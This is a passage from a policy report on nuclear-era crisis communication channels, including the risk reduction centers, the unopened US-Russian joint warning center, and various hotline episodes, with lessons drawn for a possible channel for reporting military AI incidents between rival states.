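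Russia and China signed their own launch notification agreement in 2009 and extended it in 2020 for ten years. It covers missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres fired toward the other country, so it resembles the 1971 rule more than the 1988 one. The United States and China had no such agreement when Maloney wrote in December 2024, although China had given Washington 24 hours' notice of a Pacific missile test that September.

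In August 2026, the United States and 40 other countries called on all relevant states to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches. According to Vedomosti's *Более 40 стран призвали заранее уведомлять о пусках баллистических ракет* (2026), each notice should include the general class of missile or rocket and the planned time, area and direction of launch. The call goes beyond the 1988 agreement by asking for the class and direction and by including space rockets.

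### What still passes between Washington and Moscow

Russia and the United States kept exchanging notifications after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That year, Russia sent 891 notifications under New START and the United States sent 1,182, both more than in 2021. The United States postponed a test of an intercontinental missile and left its nuclear alert level unchanged to avoid a misunderstanding. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the notifications also helped prevent misunderstandings by clearing up possible misperceptions about the movement of strategic forces.

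Russia suspended New START in February 2023 and stopped sending daily updates on its nuclear forces. The United States kept sending its own notifications until June, hoping that Russia would resume. State Department officials told TIME in 2023 that the number of notifications from Russia would probably fall to less than 10% of its 2019 level. The remaining traffic consisted of occasional missile launch notices and the regular messages that keep the line working.

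Both governments promised to keep sending launch notices. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said in June 2023 that Russia would do so under the 1988 agreement, China Daily reported. By then the United States had stopped sharing data on the status and location of its missiles and launchers.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without any treaty limits for the first time in more than half a century. On the same day, Washington and Moscow agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue suspended since 2021, according to AP's *Russia says it will stick to New START’s nuclear arms limits* (2026). The expiry probably made little difference to the centers' daily work, because the exchange of treaty data had already ended. The duty to send launch notices continues under the 1988 agreement, which has no end date, although Korotchenko described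 the notices as a New START practice that the two countries ought to preserve.

Russia appears to be meeting that duty. Ryabkov said in March 2026 that the launch notification agreement was working, according to RIA Novosti's *Соглашение с США об уведомлениях о пусках ракет работает, заявил Рябков* (2026). In May, *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026), a Pacific Forum paper, also described the exchange as continuing. In August, Russia's foreign ministry rejected the appeal by the 41 countries and said that Russia already gives the United States such notices on a reciprocal basis, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

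Most of this evidence comes from Russian officials through state media, and none of it includes a count of the notices. Russia also has an interest in looking more reliable than its critics. But the United States would know at once if Russia launched a missile without notice, and could easily embarrass Russia by announcing it.

### What the centers achieved

Gottemoeller and Zhukov conclude that the centers have been effective in minimising the risk of misunderstanding. They draw on inside knowledge. Rose Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START and later the State Department's under secretary for arms control, and much of their information comes from the American center's director. They acknowledge that there is little public evidence that the centers caused any reduction in risk. A count of messages does not show that the risk fell, and nobody can observe the accidental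 wars the centers may have prevented.

Their argument therefore rests largely on two episodes. In one, on 11 September 2001, the United States responded to the terrorist attacks by moving its forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of five alert levels. The military line to Moscow was down because a hijacked plane had hit the Pentagon. Although no agreement required it, Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, had the center tell Moscow about the change and say that it was "not directed at Russia".

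The centers were useful that day, but they may not have prevented anything. Russia's leaders could see the attacks on television, and President Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush and offer help. They had good reason to understand the American alert even without a message. The episode mainly shows that an established line can carry an unplanned message when another line fails.

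The other episode is the 1995 launch of a Norwegian research rocket. Norway had notified Russia's foreign ministry, but the notice never reached the defence ministry, and the warning crews did not know a launch was coming. President Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that the notice would have reached the right people if Norway and Russia had used the Russian center.

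This is plausible, since the center is in the defence ministry, which did not get the notice. It is still a guess, because nobody knows why the foreign ministry did not pass the notice on, and a message can also get lost inside a defence ministry. The case is better evidence of how delivery can fail within a government, since Norway had told Russia in advance and the danger arose because the notice did not get past the foreign ministry.

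The centers could have done less about the false alarm that Petrov faced in 1983, because advance notice helps explain real events that look threatening, and no missile had taken off. Washington would have had nothing to announce, and it would also have sent no notice before a surprise attack. At most, it could have sent a denial if Moscow asked.

The centers began as a line between two nuclear powers, but their uses grew beyond what their founders had in mind to include conventional forces, chemical weapons and, from 2013, cyber incidents. Routine messages also continued after most other contact between the United States and Russia had stopped. Gottemoeller and Zhukov, who propose a similar network for five nuclear powers, note that such notifications are in effect authorised in advance, so senior officials need not pick up the phone each time. This may have helped the American-Russian exchange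 last, though they do not offer it as the reason.

Routine traffic also keeps the equipment in use and the staff in practice, and it gives each side reason to believe that a message comes from the other government. An unusual message would stand out, but the 76 service and miscellaneous messages, some of which were only about maintenance, suggest that governments seldom make use of this.

### Treaties or habit?

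The centers' message traffic mostly depended on treaty obligations. Open Skies, which allowed members to fly over and photograph each other's territory, generated 578 notifications in 2020. The United States left the treaty that November, and there were none in 2021. INF messages fell from 12 in 2017 to none after that treaty ended in 2019. When Russia suspended New START, hundreds of messages a year stopped, even though the two sides had 35 years of practice and the line, staff and formats were all still in place.

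The launch notices survived, but habit alone doesn't explain this, because they also rest on an agreement. It helped that the agreement required little and was separate from the dispute over arms limits. Russia could refuse American inspections of its nuclear bases in protest over Ukraine and still have good reason to announce a missile test, since a false alarm in Washington would endanger Russia as well.

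It therefore makes sense to judge the centers by the purpose of each kind of message. The launch notices probably do reduce the risk of a mistaken response, because they give a warning crew a specific fact when it needs one. The larger flow of treaty data worked more slowly, by giving each side a better picture of the other's forces. Satellites and other intelligence provided part of the same picture. Gottemoeller told TIME that the United States does not depend on notifications alone to follow Russia's forces, but had lost something when they stopped.

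Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest measuring how quickly the centers translate and pass on messages such as launch notices. That would show whether the centers do their job, but Gottemoeller and Zhukov add that reducing the risk depends on who reads the messages and how those readers react.

An AI center would start with less work than the NRRCs did. The INF Treaty supplied almost all of the NRRCs' work within months of their opening, and no comparable treaty covers military AI. If A and B wanted to exchange messages regularly, they would have to agree on events to announce, such as sea trials of uncrewed vessels. They could borrow much of the 1988 format: a date, an area that the sender may draw larger than necessary, and a period of validity that allows for bad weather.

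## Why did the US-Russian Joint Data Exchange Center never open?

The JDEC would have let officers from each side see what the other side's warning system had detected, whereas the NRRCs pass on what each government chooses to announce. Washington and Moscow signed an agreement, picked a building and agreed on staffing in detail. Eight years later, they were still arguing about taxes and who would pay for accidents at the site. That dispute held up construction, but it probably lasted so long because neither government wanted the center enough to give way.

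### The Norwegian rocket and the failing satellites

Early on 25 January 1995, NASA and Norwegian scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII research rocket from an island off Norway to study the Northern Lights. Rockets had often flown from the site, but this one looked to a Russian radar like a Trident, the missile that American submarines carry. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out why. The first two stages dropped away too low for the radar to see. The third burned out below the radar's horizon, then coasted into view behind the fourth, about where a Trident's discarded first stage would have been. The rocket also shed its nosecone at about the same height and speed as a Trident does.

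Although the rocket was flying away from Russia, its path crossed the route that missiles from the main American bases would take to Moscow. A Trident missile on that path could have set off nuclear explosions at high altitude to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. The alarm reached President Yeltsin. Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes, until it neared the top of its flight, and then ended the alert.

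It is hard to say how dangerous those minutes were, because Russia has never officially disclosed the details (Podvig, *Reducing the risk of accidental launch*, 2005). Its military insists that the system worked as intended by stopping the alarm in time. Forden and colleagues believe that satellites helped. Russia had nine early-warning satellites in elongated orbits, which could see the American land-based missile fields and would have shown that no missiles had been launched from them. The satellites could not detect submarine launches from the Atlantic or the Pacific, which may explain why the alert lasted as long as it did.

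By 2000 Russia had lost much of this second check. Most of those satellites had failed or were drifting out of control, and an American estimate put the system's useful coverage at no more than 17 hours a day. Only one of the satellites in higher, fixed positions still worked. Russia had also lost an important radar in Latvia. Seven finished satellites sat on the ground because Russia could not or would not pay to launch them.

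The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses costs for the American Congress, studied how better access to warning data might keep Russia from launching missiles because of an error. The options included a joint center and a dedicated telephone line to Moscow, which would carry filtered American satellite data and cost about $5 million over five years.

### A rehearsal in Colorado

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced on 2 September 1998 that they would share warning data. Steinbruner (2001) writes in *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* that there had been little preparation and that officials on both sides tended to treat the plan as a symbolic exercise. Talks on the plan stopped in spring 1999, when Russia objected to NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia.

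The "millennium bug" revived US-Russian cooperation on missile warning. Many computers stored the year as two digits, and nobody could be certain how warning systems would behave when 1999 became 2000. On 13 September 1999 the two countries' defence ministers agreed to open a temporary Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado Springs. *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data* (Kozaryn, 1999) reported that the Americans promised to give Russian observers there missile warning information and real-time news of other worrying events, such as an aircraft entering the wrong airspace because of a computer fault.

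Eighteen Russian officers worked at the base with American counterparts from 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000. They sat near, but not in, the main American warning center inside Cheyenne Mountain. Both sides reportedly found the work pleasant, and no major problems occurred at the new year. Steinbruner does not list any launches that the officers watched together, so his account is better evidence that they got along than that they could have handled an alarm.

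The Colorado center showed that the two militaries could set up a shared warning room quickly, since the first shift began about three months after the signing. The conditions were unusually easy, with an existing American base, a fixed deadline, and a bug for which neither government was to blame. Of these nuclear-era arrangements, the center is the closest to one for AI incidents, because its purpose was to keep a software failure from being mistaken for an attack.

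### What the two sides agreed in 2000

Presidents Clinton and Putin signed the memorandum for a permanent center in Moscow on 4 June 2000. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) gives the address as 16 Tayninskaya Street. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* describes the site as an old schoolhouse north of Moscow and puts the center's cost at $7 million.

Each side would appoint a head, and the two heads would run the center together with equal rights. Two Americans and two Russians would make up each shift, with six crews taking turns. Counting everyone, there would be 16 Americans and 81 Russians, including 50 Russian security staff and six people in the kitchen. The center would report launches in three phases:

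| Phase | Launches that each side would report |
|---|---|
| I | Both sides' intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, and nearly all their space rockets |
| II | Also both sides' other ballistic missiles with a range above 1,500 km or a peak altitude above 500 km |
| III | Also other states' larger missiles and space rockets heading over or towards either side's territory, and any foreign launch that might confuse the other side's warning system |

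The phases had no dates. A joint commission, usually led by senior defence officials, would have to agree on each step, so either side could delay the next one. A Pentagon official told reporters that the third phase might come within a few months of the first.

The first phase may not have covered the 1995 rocket. The Black Brant was not a weapon and put nothing into orbit, though it might have counted as a space rocket, which the memorandum defines as one that delivers an object into "earth orbit or outer space". The third phase would have covered it more clearly, as a launch from another country that could be misread. Either side could also report extra events whenever it liked.

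### What a duty officer would have seen

The center would have had two sets of displays, one for Russian data and one for American, which officers would have compared by eye. Besides the basic facts about each launch, the displays would have shown whether one object or several had taken off. Video links would eventually have carried the same images to the national warning centers.

To protect their sensors, both sides would filter the data, leave out its source and round the figures. They would give times to the nearest minute, positions to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, and directions to the nearest degree. A heading could then be off by half a degree, which would shift the calculated landing point by more than 50 kilometres over an 8,000-kilometre flight. Steinbruner judged that impact points calculated from these figures would be too crude for military use.

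The center would still have been useful to a Russian officer on an ordinary night. If his radar picked up an unexpected rocket, he could check the American screen to see whether the Americans had detected it too, what type they thought it was and where it was heading. On most nights he could also see that nobody had detected an attack. Steinbruner expected the center to do modest good in such conditions.

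In an attack, though, the officer would have lacked the facts his commanders most needed. "Multiple launch" could mean two missiles or two hundred. He would not have known their exact targets, and the American data included no estimate of error, so he could not easily have told whether a small difference between the screens mattered. If his radar showed a missile but the American screen showed nothing, he could have asked the American officer beside him, but that officer would have been looking at the same filtered data. The memorandum left the joint commission to agree later on a procedure for resolving such cases.

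Steinbruner pointed out that the United States already gave much the same filtered information to its allies and its own regional commands. American officials sincerely regarded the offer as a major gesture, and it was one by Cold War standards. But it was much less than Russia would have needed to make up for the satellites it had lost.

### Taxes, liability and politics

The memorandum took effect on the day it was signed, and the United States and Russia intended to open the center 365 days later. They agreed to split the costs equally, but put off deciding who would pay taxes and customs duties on the equipment and who would be liable if something went wrong. The memorandum also banned construction work, apart from design, until agreements on liability were in force.

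In December 2000 the two foreign ministers signed a further understanding on announcing launches, in advance and as they happened. A month later George W. Bush became president. His administration, which was keener on missile defence than Clinton's and suspicious of Clinton's projects, put the center under review. When Bush and Putin first met in June 2001, the month the center was due to be ready, the building stood abandoned on an overgrown lot and local teenagers were reportedly drinking there.

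Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction. American officials said they did not want to set a precedent on taxes that might cause trouble elsewhere. Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, told a seminar that the hold-up "essentially boils down to diplomatic issues" (Fox News, 2015; the article is dated 2015 but describes events of 2001). He thought testing could start at the end of 2002 if the two sides settled these issues within two months.

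Seven years later, lawyers from the two countries were still negotiating. The leaked U.S. State Department cable *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008) records a day of talks at the Russian foreign ministry. The Americans had based their draft liability terms on a 2006 agreement about disposing of plutonium. Alexander Bavykin, who led the Russian side, asked why a center with no nuclear material needed such terms, and what damage the Americans expected. John Arbogast, his American counterpart, gave as examples a drunken visitor wrecking the computers, an accident in the car park, and a design fault that made a terrorist attack on the building more harmful to its neighbours.

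The Russians provisionally accepted that the two governments would not sue each other, and they accepted limited protection for American government staff. They would not extend that protection to American contractors, who in their view should buy insurance and be subject to Russian law. Bavykin said his ministry could not defend immunity for private firms before the Russian parliament. The Americans said they would study the point in Washington.

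Taxes came up towards the end, when a Russian colonel wanted to exempt "necessary" equipment from tax instead of "any" equipment, and to remove contractors from that text. An American lawyer objected that the United States might then pay more than its half. The Russian finance ministry still had to give its view, and Bavykin could not promise an answer within two weeks.

The Americans had a real reason to hold out over taxes and liability, even though the center was cheap and the two governments had already agreed on liability for plutonium. A concession on a small project could have weakened the American position on larger ones, and the small project was easier to give up. On the Russian side, Forden and colleagues found that knowledgeable people suspected the United States of wanting the center mainly to study the weaknesses of Russia's warning system. These concerns would not have blocked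 the center if a president had cared enough to overrule them, but after 2000 none did.

The memorandum was due to expire after ten years, on 4 June 2010, unless both governments agreed to extend it. It is unclear whether they did. The Clinton Library's *Joint Data Exchange Center*, a guide to its records, describes the center in the present tense as staffed 24 hours a day. This matches the plan of 2000, but the center planned for Tayninskaya Street never opened.

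### The data fusion proposal of 2011

The two sides revived the idea in another form during talks on missile defence. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Woolsey Misinformed on Missile Defense Cooperation with Russia* (2011), they were discussing a Joint Data Fusion Center that would combine warning data about launches from other states, such as Iran. The center would give NATO officers access to data from Russian radars near the Iranian border.

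This plan avoided one weakness of the JDEC. Russia would no longer depend on American data about American missiles, and it had something to offer that NATO wanted. Steinbruner had noticed in 2001 that the Russians already leaned this way, because they thought they had a better chance of getting good data from Washington about a third country than about the routes that American missiles would fly. But he also saw that precise data about an Iranian missile would show Russia how good American sensors were, since they work in much the same way everywhere.

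Politics also made cooperation difficult. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, warned that the Obama administration might give missile defence secrets to Russia. A Senate bill supported cooperation only if it did not limit American missile defences, and called for steps to protect classified information. By June 2011 the talks had run into trouble, and the fusion center never opened either.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), cooperation on missile defence required both sides to see the same threat and believe that their own security called for a response. They also had to think that working together would improve that response, and the cooperation had to reduce tensions. The first condition was probably the hardest to meet. Washington worried about Iranian missiles, while Moscow had objected for years to the American defences meant to stop them.

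Relations got worse after that. In *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, Ryabikhin (2019) described distrust and a lack of contact between the two militaries, and warned that both raised the risk of accidental conflict.

### Would Russia have believed the American screen?

Some critics thought the center would be useless even if it opened. A paper from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, called it "inherently ineffective" because the Russians might not believe American data. It proposed that the United States help Russia repair its own satellites instead. Geoffrey Forden, who had worked on the question at CBO, made the same case at the 2001 seminar and stressed that the doubts would be greatest when tensions were high.

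A little arithmetic shows when this objection works. Suppose a Russian officer's radar raises an alarm and he puts the odds of a real attack at 1 to 10. The American screen shows nothing. If there is no attack, the screen should be empty. If there is one, the Americans may have blanked the screen, and he gives this a probability $q$. His new odds are

$$\text{odds after} = q \times \text{odds before}.$$

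If he is 90% sure that an attacker would hide its missiles, a clear screen lowers the odds of an attack only from 10 in 100 to 9 in 100. If he thinks the chance is 10%, perhaps because such a deception would be hard to arrange, the odds fall to 1 in 100. These numbers are invented, but they show that the center's value in a crisis would have depended on how much Russians trusted the Americans to be honest, and they would have had little trust then.

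The usual reply is that agreement between two independent systems is itself evidence. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, notes that warning crews generally look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles: satellites that detect the heat of a rocket engine and radars that track the missile in flight. If American satellites and Russian radars had both shown a single rocket leaving Norway and heading away from Russia, a faulty radar would have been a very unlikely explanation.

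Comparing data from the two countries' warning systems guards against malfunction better than against deception. The comparison works only for places that both systems cover, and Russia most needed help with the Pacific, where it had no working sensors. There, an empty American screen would have been Russia's only evidence that no missiles were coming. Months of matching reports on test launches could have shown the Russians that the American data was accurate in peacetime, but a state planning a surprise attack would also report its tests accurately.

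Podvig was more worried that the exchange could do harm. He argued that if one side detects an attack that the other does not report, the exchange can itself create a misunderstanding, even though it is meant to handle exactly this case. Officers would resolve the discrepancy in calm times, but in a crisis a missing report might look like proof of deception. Steinbruner shared part of this concern and called a center that worked well until a confrontation "a potential catastrophe waiting to happen".

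Podvig also doubted the critics' remedy. Russian commanders had watched their satellites decline for years and had learned not to rely on them, so they were less likely to act on a false alarm. Suddenly repairing the satellites might give commanders more confidence in them than the equipment deserved. Past false alerts support the Cato paper on this point, since in three of the four it counts, satellites reassured leaders that no attack was under way. A satellite system caused the fourth, which Petrov faced in 1983.

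Steinbruner wanted the two countries to go much further than the memorandum and share the raw output of their sensors and the software that interprets it, so that both would learn of any launch at the same moment and with the same precision. Neither could then surprise the other. He thought the United States would gain more than it gave up, but he doubted that officials on either side would propose the idea.

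The critics were probably right about a suspected surprise attack, but less right about events like the one in 1995. A screen showing one rocket, its launch site and its heading could have helped Moscow even if nobody there believed American denials, because Russian radars could check most of that information. The center failed before Russian officers saw any American data there, so the disbelief that the critics predicted did not cause its failure.

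### What would go wrong again with AI

A joint center for military AI would need a site, and the host would again have to decide about taxes, visas and lawsuits. Two linked national offices avoid most of this, which is one reason why the NRRCs opened within a year of the signing and the JDEC never did. The legal problems would be worst for a shared computing facility. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 that any equipment for the JDEC would remain subject to each side's export laws. That mattered little for display screens, but advanced AI chips are among the goods that the United States tries hardest to keep out of China, so a facility on Chinese soil might need an exception to US policy before it could operate.

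Governments could prevent some of the delay by settling liability and taxes before they sign, or by using a site where such rules already apply, as they did in Colorado. They can do less about a change of president or a dispute over another issue. The Kosovo conflict interrupted the 1999 talks, and missile defence overshadowed the 2001 and 2011 talks. Plans for an AI center could lose momentum just as easily in a dispute over Taiwan or trade.

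Secrecy would cause more difficulty with military AI than it did with missiles. In the missile case, the side with better sensors feared that its data would reveal how good they were, and the side with worse sensors feared that the center would expose its gaps. A state that explains why its AI failed might reveal both its capabilities and its weaknesses. If A told B that its uncrewed vessel mistakes patrol boats for attackers in heavy rain, B would learn something about how A's classifier works and would also know to send its boats when it rains heavily.

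The trust problem is also worse for AI, because B has no sensor that could confirm A's account of why the software fired. The Cato paper suggested that joint centers might work better between China, India and Pakistan, because the data would come from American and Russian sensors, whose owners had no part in the conflict. An outside state could likewise give A and B a reliable track of the vessel, but it would be no better able than B to confirm why the software fired.

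## Do rivals use crisis channels, and do messages arrive in time?

The JDEC never opened, so nobody knows how officers would have used it in a crisis. Rivals have used other channels unevenly. Washington and Moscow exchanged hotline messages during two Middle East wars, sometimes within the hour. China has often declined American calls when tensions were high, and India took two days to acknowledge that it had accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. Even the fastest of these exchanges took about half an hour. A message that takes that long can still affect what commanders order next, although it would arrive too late to stop a clash between automated systems.

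### The hotline in the Six-Day War

Israel attacked Egypt on 5 June 1967, and the hotline carried its first substantive message later that day. President Johnson heard about the war at 4:30 a.m. Washington time. A message from Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin arrived at 7:59, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Moscow had sent it 12 minutes earlier, according to The Liberty Incident, a personal website that reproduces some of the messages. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, so the defence secretary had the line extended to the White House. Johnson replied at 8:57.

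During the Six-Day War, Kosygin used the hotline to call for an end to the fighting and ask Johnson to put pressure on Israel. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, point out that the message would have been just as useful a few hours later through an embassy. It mentioned only Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had also been fighting for hours, so Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet leaders drafted it before the fighting began. Neither side had used the hotline in the three weeks before the war, when a message might have helped prevent it.

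On 8 June, Johnson used the line much as its designers had intended. Israeli forces had attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and the United States was sending aircraft to the scene, which the Soviet Union or Egypt could have taken for an American intervention. Johnson told Kosygin about the attack and said the aircraft were only going to investigate. Kosygin, who had not known about the attack, passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. A could send B a similar message about its uncrewed vessel, although Johnson had an easier task because the United States was the victim.

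Other messages that week arrived late because the governments were slow. Soviet leaders agreed on a message in a session that ended at 3 a.m. on 6 June, but did not send it for more than ten hours. Johnson's reply took another five hours. By the time it reached Moscow, the two countries' ambassadors at the United Nations had been meeting for 43 minutes, and the American ambassador had to tell his counterpart what Johnson had written.

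The same reply did settle a factual dispute. The Soviet press had accused the United States of joining the attack on Egypt, and Johnson told Kosygin to check, since "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its ships' crews in the Mediterranean, who had seen no American planes taking part, and the Soviet media dropped the accusation. Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so American diplomats kept denying it.

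On 10 June Kosygin also used the hotline to threaten that the Soviet Union would take action, "including military", unless Israel stopped fighting. The two leaders exchanged six messages in a little over three hours, in which the Americans assured Kosygin that Israel was about to stop and did not intend to occupy Damascus. Simon and Simon give most of the credit for the peaceful outcome to the calm American reaction. They also see a danger in the line's speed. A Soviet intelligence officer had orders to find out over lunch how the United States would respond to an intervention, but the leaders had finished their exchange by the time he met his American contact.

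### The nuclear alert of 1973

During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained over the hotline that Israel had broken a ceasefire. The American copy of his message, *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), is marked 12:36 p.m. on 23 October. Nixon replied 34 minutes later, at 1:10 p.m.

A more dangerous letter arrived at 10 p.m. the next day, apparently through the Soviet ambassador and not over the hotline. *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973) proposed that the two countries send troops to Egypt together and warned that the Soviet Union might otherwise act alone. Nixon later wrote, "Words were not making our point—we needed action". Early on 25 October the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3. Washington's written reply reached the Soviet embassy at 5:40 a.m., more than seven and a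 half hours after the letter. According to Dobrynin's *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft* (1973), the embassy had learned of the alert from the radio before the White House called.

The American center explained the September 2001 alert to Moscow. Unlike that alert, the 1973 one was directed at the Soviet Union, so Washington did not want to offer reassurance. Brezhnev responded the same day by offering to cooperate on ceasefire observers. Nixon explained the American reaction over the hotline on 27 October, two days after the alert.

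American officials took Brezhnev's letter as a serious challenge. A later study summarised by Russia Matters finds "a case of bad crisis management", not an attempt to undermine the United States. If the study is right, Washington misread a letter that had arrived promptly from the person in charge, and a faster channel would not have prevented the mistake.

### American calls to Beijing

The United States and China set up a presidential hotline in 1998. Clinton used it that year to ask President Jiang Zemin to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons, according to RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore. Pakistan went ahead with its tests.

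American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, and Clinton wanted to tell Jiang that it was a mistake. Jiang refused to take the call for several days. The two spoke on 14 May, a week after the bombing, at Clinton's request (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference*, 2000). Clinton gave his explanation, expressed regret and promised an investigation.

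On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter about 70 miles off Hainan and had to land on the island. China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador, according to War on the Rocks. Pacific Forum (2022) gives the delay as 24 hours.

What happened on the presidential line is less clear. The Wire China, citing President Bush's memoir, reports roughly 12 attempts to reach Jiang over several days. But Digital Journal reports that Bush and his aides thought a hotline call would be premature, and Cole (2001), in *China*, reported that Bush credited the crew's release to his decision not to telephone. Bush may have held back at first and called later, but Cole's report is hard to reconcile with the memoir. The episode is therefore good evidence that the foreign ministry was slow, but weaker evidence that China ignored the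 presidential hotline.

The American and Chinese defence ministries opened a separate line, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. Pacific Forum finds that officials used it regularly for routine business but apparently not in 2016, when a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone. They reportedly used it in 2020, when the Pentagon learned that China feared a surprise attack. According to Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, General Mark Milley, then the top American officer, allegedly promised to call his Chinese counterpart before any American attack.

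China did not use the line when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. Some press reports say Beijing suspended it. Elmgren and Koh write that China never formally did so, but cancelled several related military dialogues and made the line effectively unusable. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon over US territory, China declined a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. The two countries' presidents agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts.

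### Why China withholds contact

China's defence ministry said its refusal in 2023 was because Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue, according to RSIS's *A Crisis in Communication*. On this view, military contact is part of a good relationship, and the side that damages the relationship should not expect contact to continue as before. Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, made a related argument at a conference in Singapore that June, saying the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from Chinese waters and airspace.

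A channel that makes close encounters safer may also make them easier to continue. Michael Green, a former White House adviser on Asia, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that China avoids steps that might normalise what it sees as provocative behaviour. If American commanders worry that nobody will answer, they may keep their distance. But when nobody answers, an apology or a correction can't get through, as in 1999.

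China accepts some crisis channels. It agreed to a naval hotline with Vietnam but has repeatedly avoided using one with the Philippines, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has pointed to the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea as a model for managing US-Chinese competition.

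Supporters of risk reduction centers might reply that routine technical messages are harder to suspend than a leaders' call. A defence minister who answers the telephone during a dispute appears to make a concession, but a duty officer can receive a notice without giving that impression, even if nobody in Beijing wants to talk. The United States and Russia kept exchanging launch notices during the war in Ukraine, which supports this argument. However, Russia stopped the New START notifications in the same period, and the dialogues that China cancelled in 2022 included working-level talks on safety at sea. Routine messages probably survive a dispute when both sides need them and they carry little political meaning.

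### The working group in November 2026

American and Chinese officers discussed the problem again in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, at a meeting of the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group. Cynthia Carras of the Pentagon's policy office and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the Chinese military's international cooperation office led the talks. The two sides agreed that practical communication measures are important, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). They also discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly, but the Pentagon announced no new line or procedure.

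The group first met in October 2020, according to Defense-Aerospace (2020). Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* reports that a Chinese defence ministry spokesman counted this meeting as the group's fourth. The group has therefore missed several years, although the Pentagon calls the meeting annual.

China's foreign ministry announced on 26 September that China and the United States would speed up work on a memorandum about crisis communication and prevention. According to Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*, the announcement did not specify the memorandum's contents, and American statements after the September summit did not mention it. This work on military communication is separate from the AI incident channel that the two governments agreed on at the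 same time.

The two navies then held safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and reviewed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Those rules, set out in the 2014 understandings, seem to exclude uncrewed vessels.

The talks may not last through the next dispute if they depend on agreement between the U.S. and Chinese presidents. The Chinese spokesman described the November meeting as a way to carry out what the two presidents had agreed. By contrast, Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, said in the 2026 *DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy* that he wanted military communication to endure "regardless of broader strategic dynamics".

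### India's accidental missile

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. Analysts identified it as a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile. It flew for about seven minutes, carried no live warhead and came down near the town of Mian Channu without killing anyone. Pakistan's military publicly described the flight the next day. India acknowledged the launch on 11 March and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance.

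The two armies already had a hotline between their directors of military operations, and had used it a year earlier to renew a ceasefire. Pakistan complained that India had not used it to report the launch. The two countries also had an agreement to announce missile tests, but it covered only ballistic missiles.

India first blamed a malfunction. In August 2022, its air force dismissed three officers after an inquiry found that they had not followed standard procedures. The first account may have been an honest early guess, but a suspicious Pakistani officer could reasonably have asked why the explanation had changed.

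Pakistan did not retaliate, but India's statement came too late to explain Pakistan's restraint in the first two days. A single unarmed missile in peacetime did not look much like the start of a war. If the missile had hit a crowded building during a border clash, Pakistan might not have waited two days for an explanation.

### Cyber incidents on the nuclear link

In June 2013, Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on three links for cyber incidents, the closest precedent for a software channel. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about threats. The NRRCs would carry urgent questions and notices about serious incidents around the clock. The White House cybersecurity coordinator and a senior Russian security official would have a secure telephone line for crises.

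This division of labour suits software. Technicians can compare malicious code before anyone accuses a government, and a duty officer can ask about an attack without involving a president. The governments also saved time by using a link their staff already tested every day.

The best-known message sent over the NRRC link concerned election interference rather than an accident. On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, the Obama administration used the link to warn Russia against interfering, according to press accounts. Officials later said they had seen no major attack on voting systems on election day, but the message may not have been the reason. Obama had already warned Putin in person in September, and Russia may never have planned such an attack. Stolen emails continued to appear online after the message.

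The warning therefore reached Moscow in time, but its effect is uncertain. It was also an accusation, sent over a link meant to prevent misunderstandings. Neither government has publicly described using the link to admit that its own software had got out of control, which is the message A would need to send.

### How much a few cases can show

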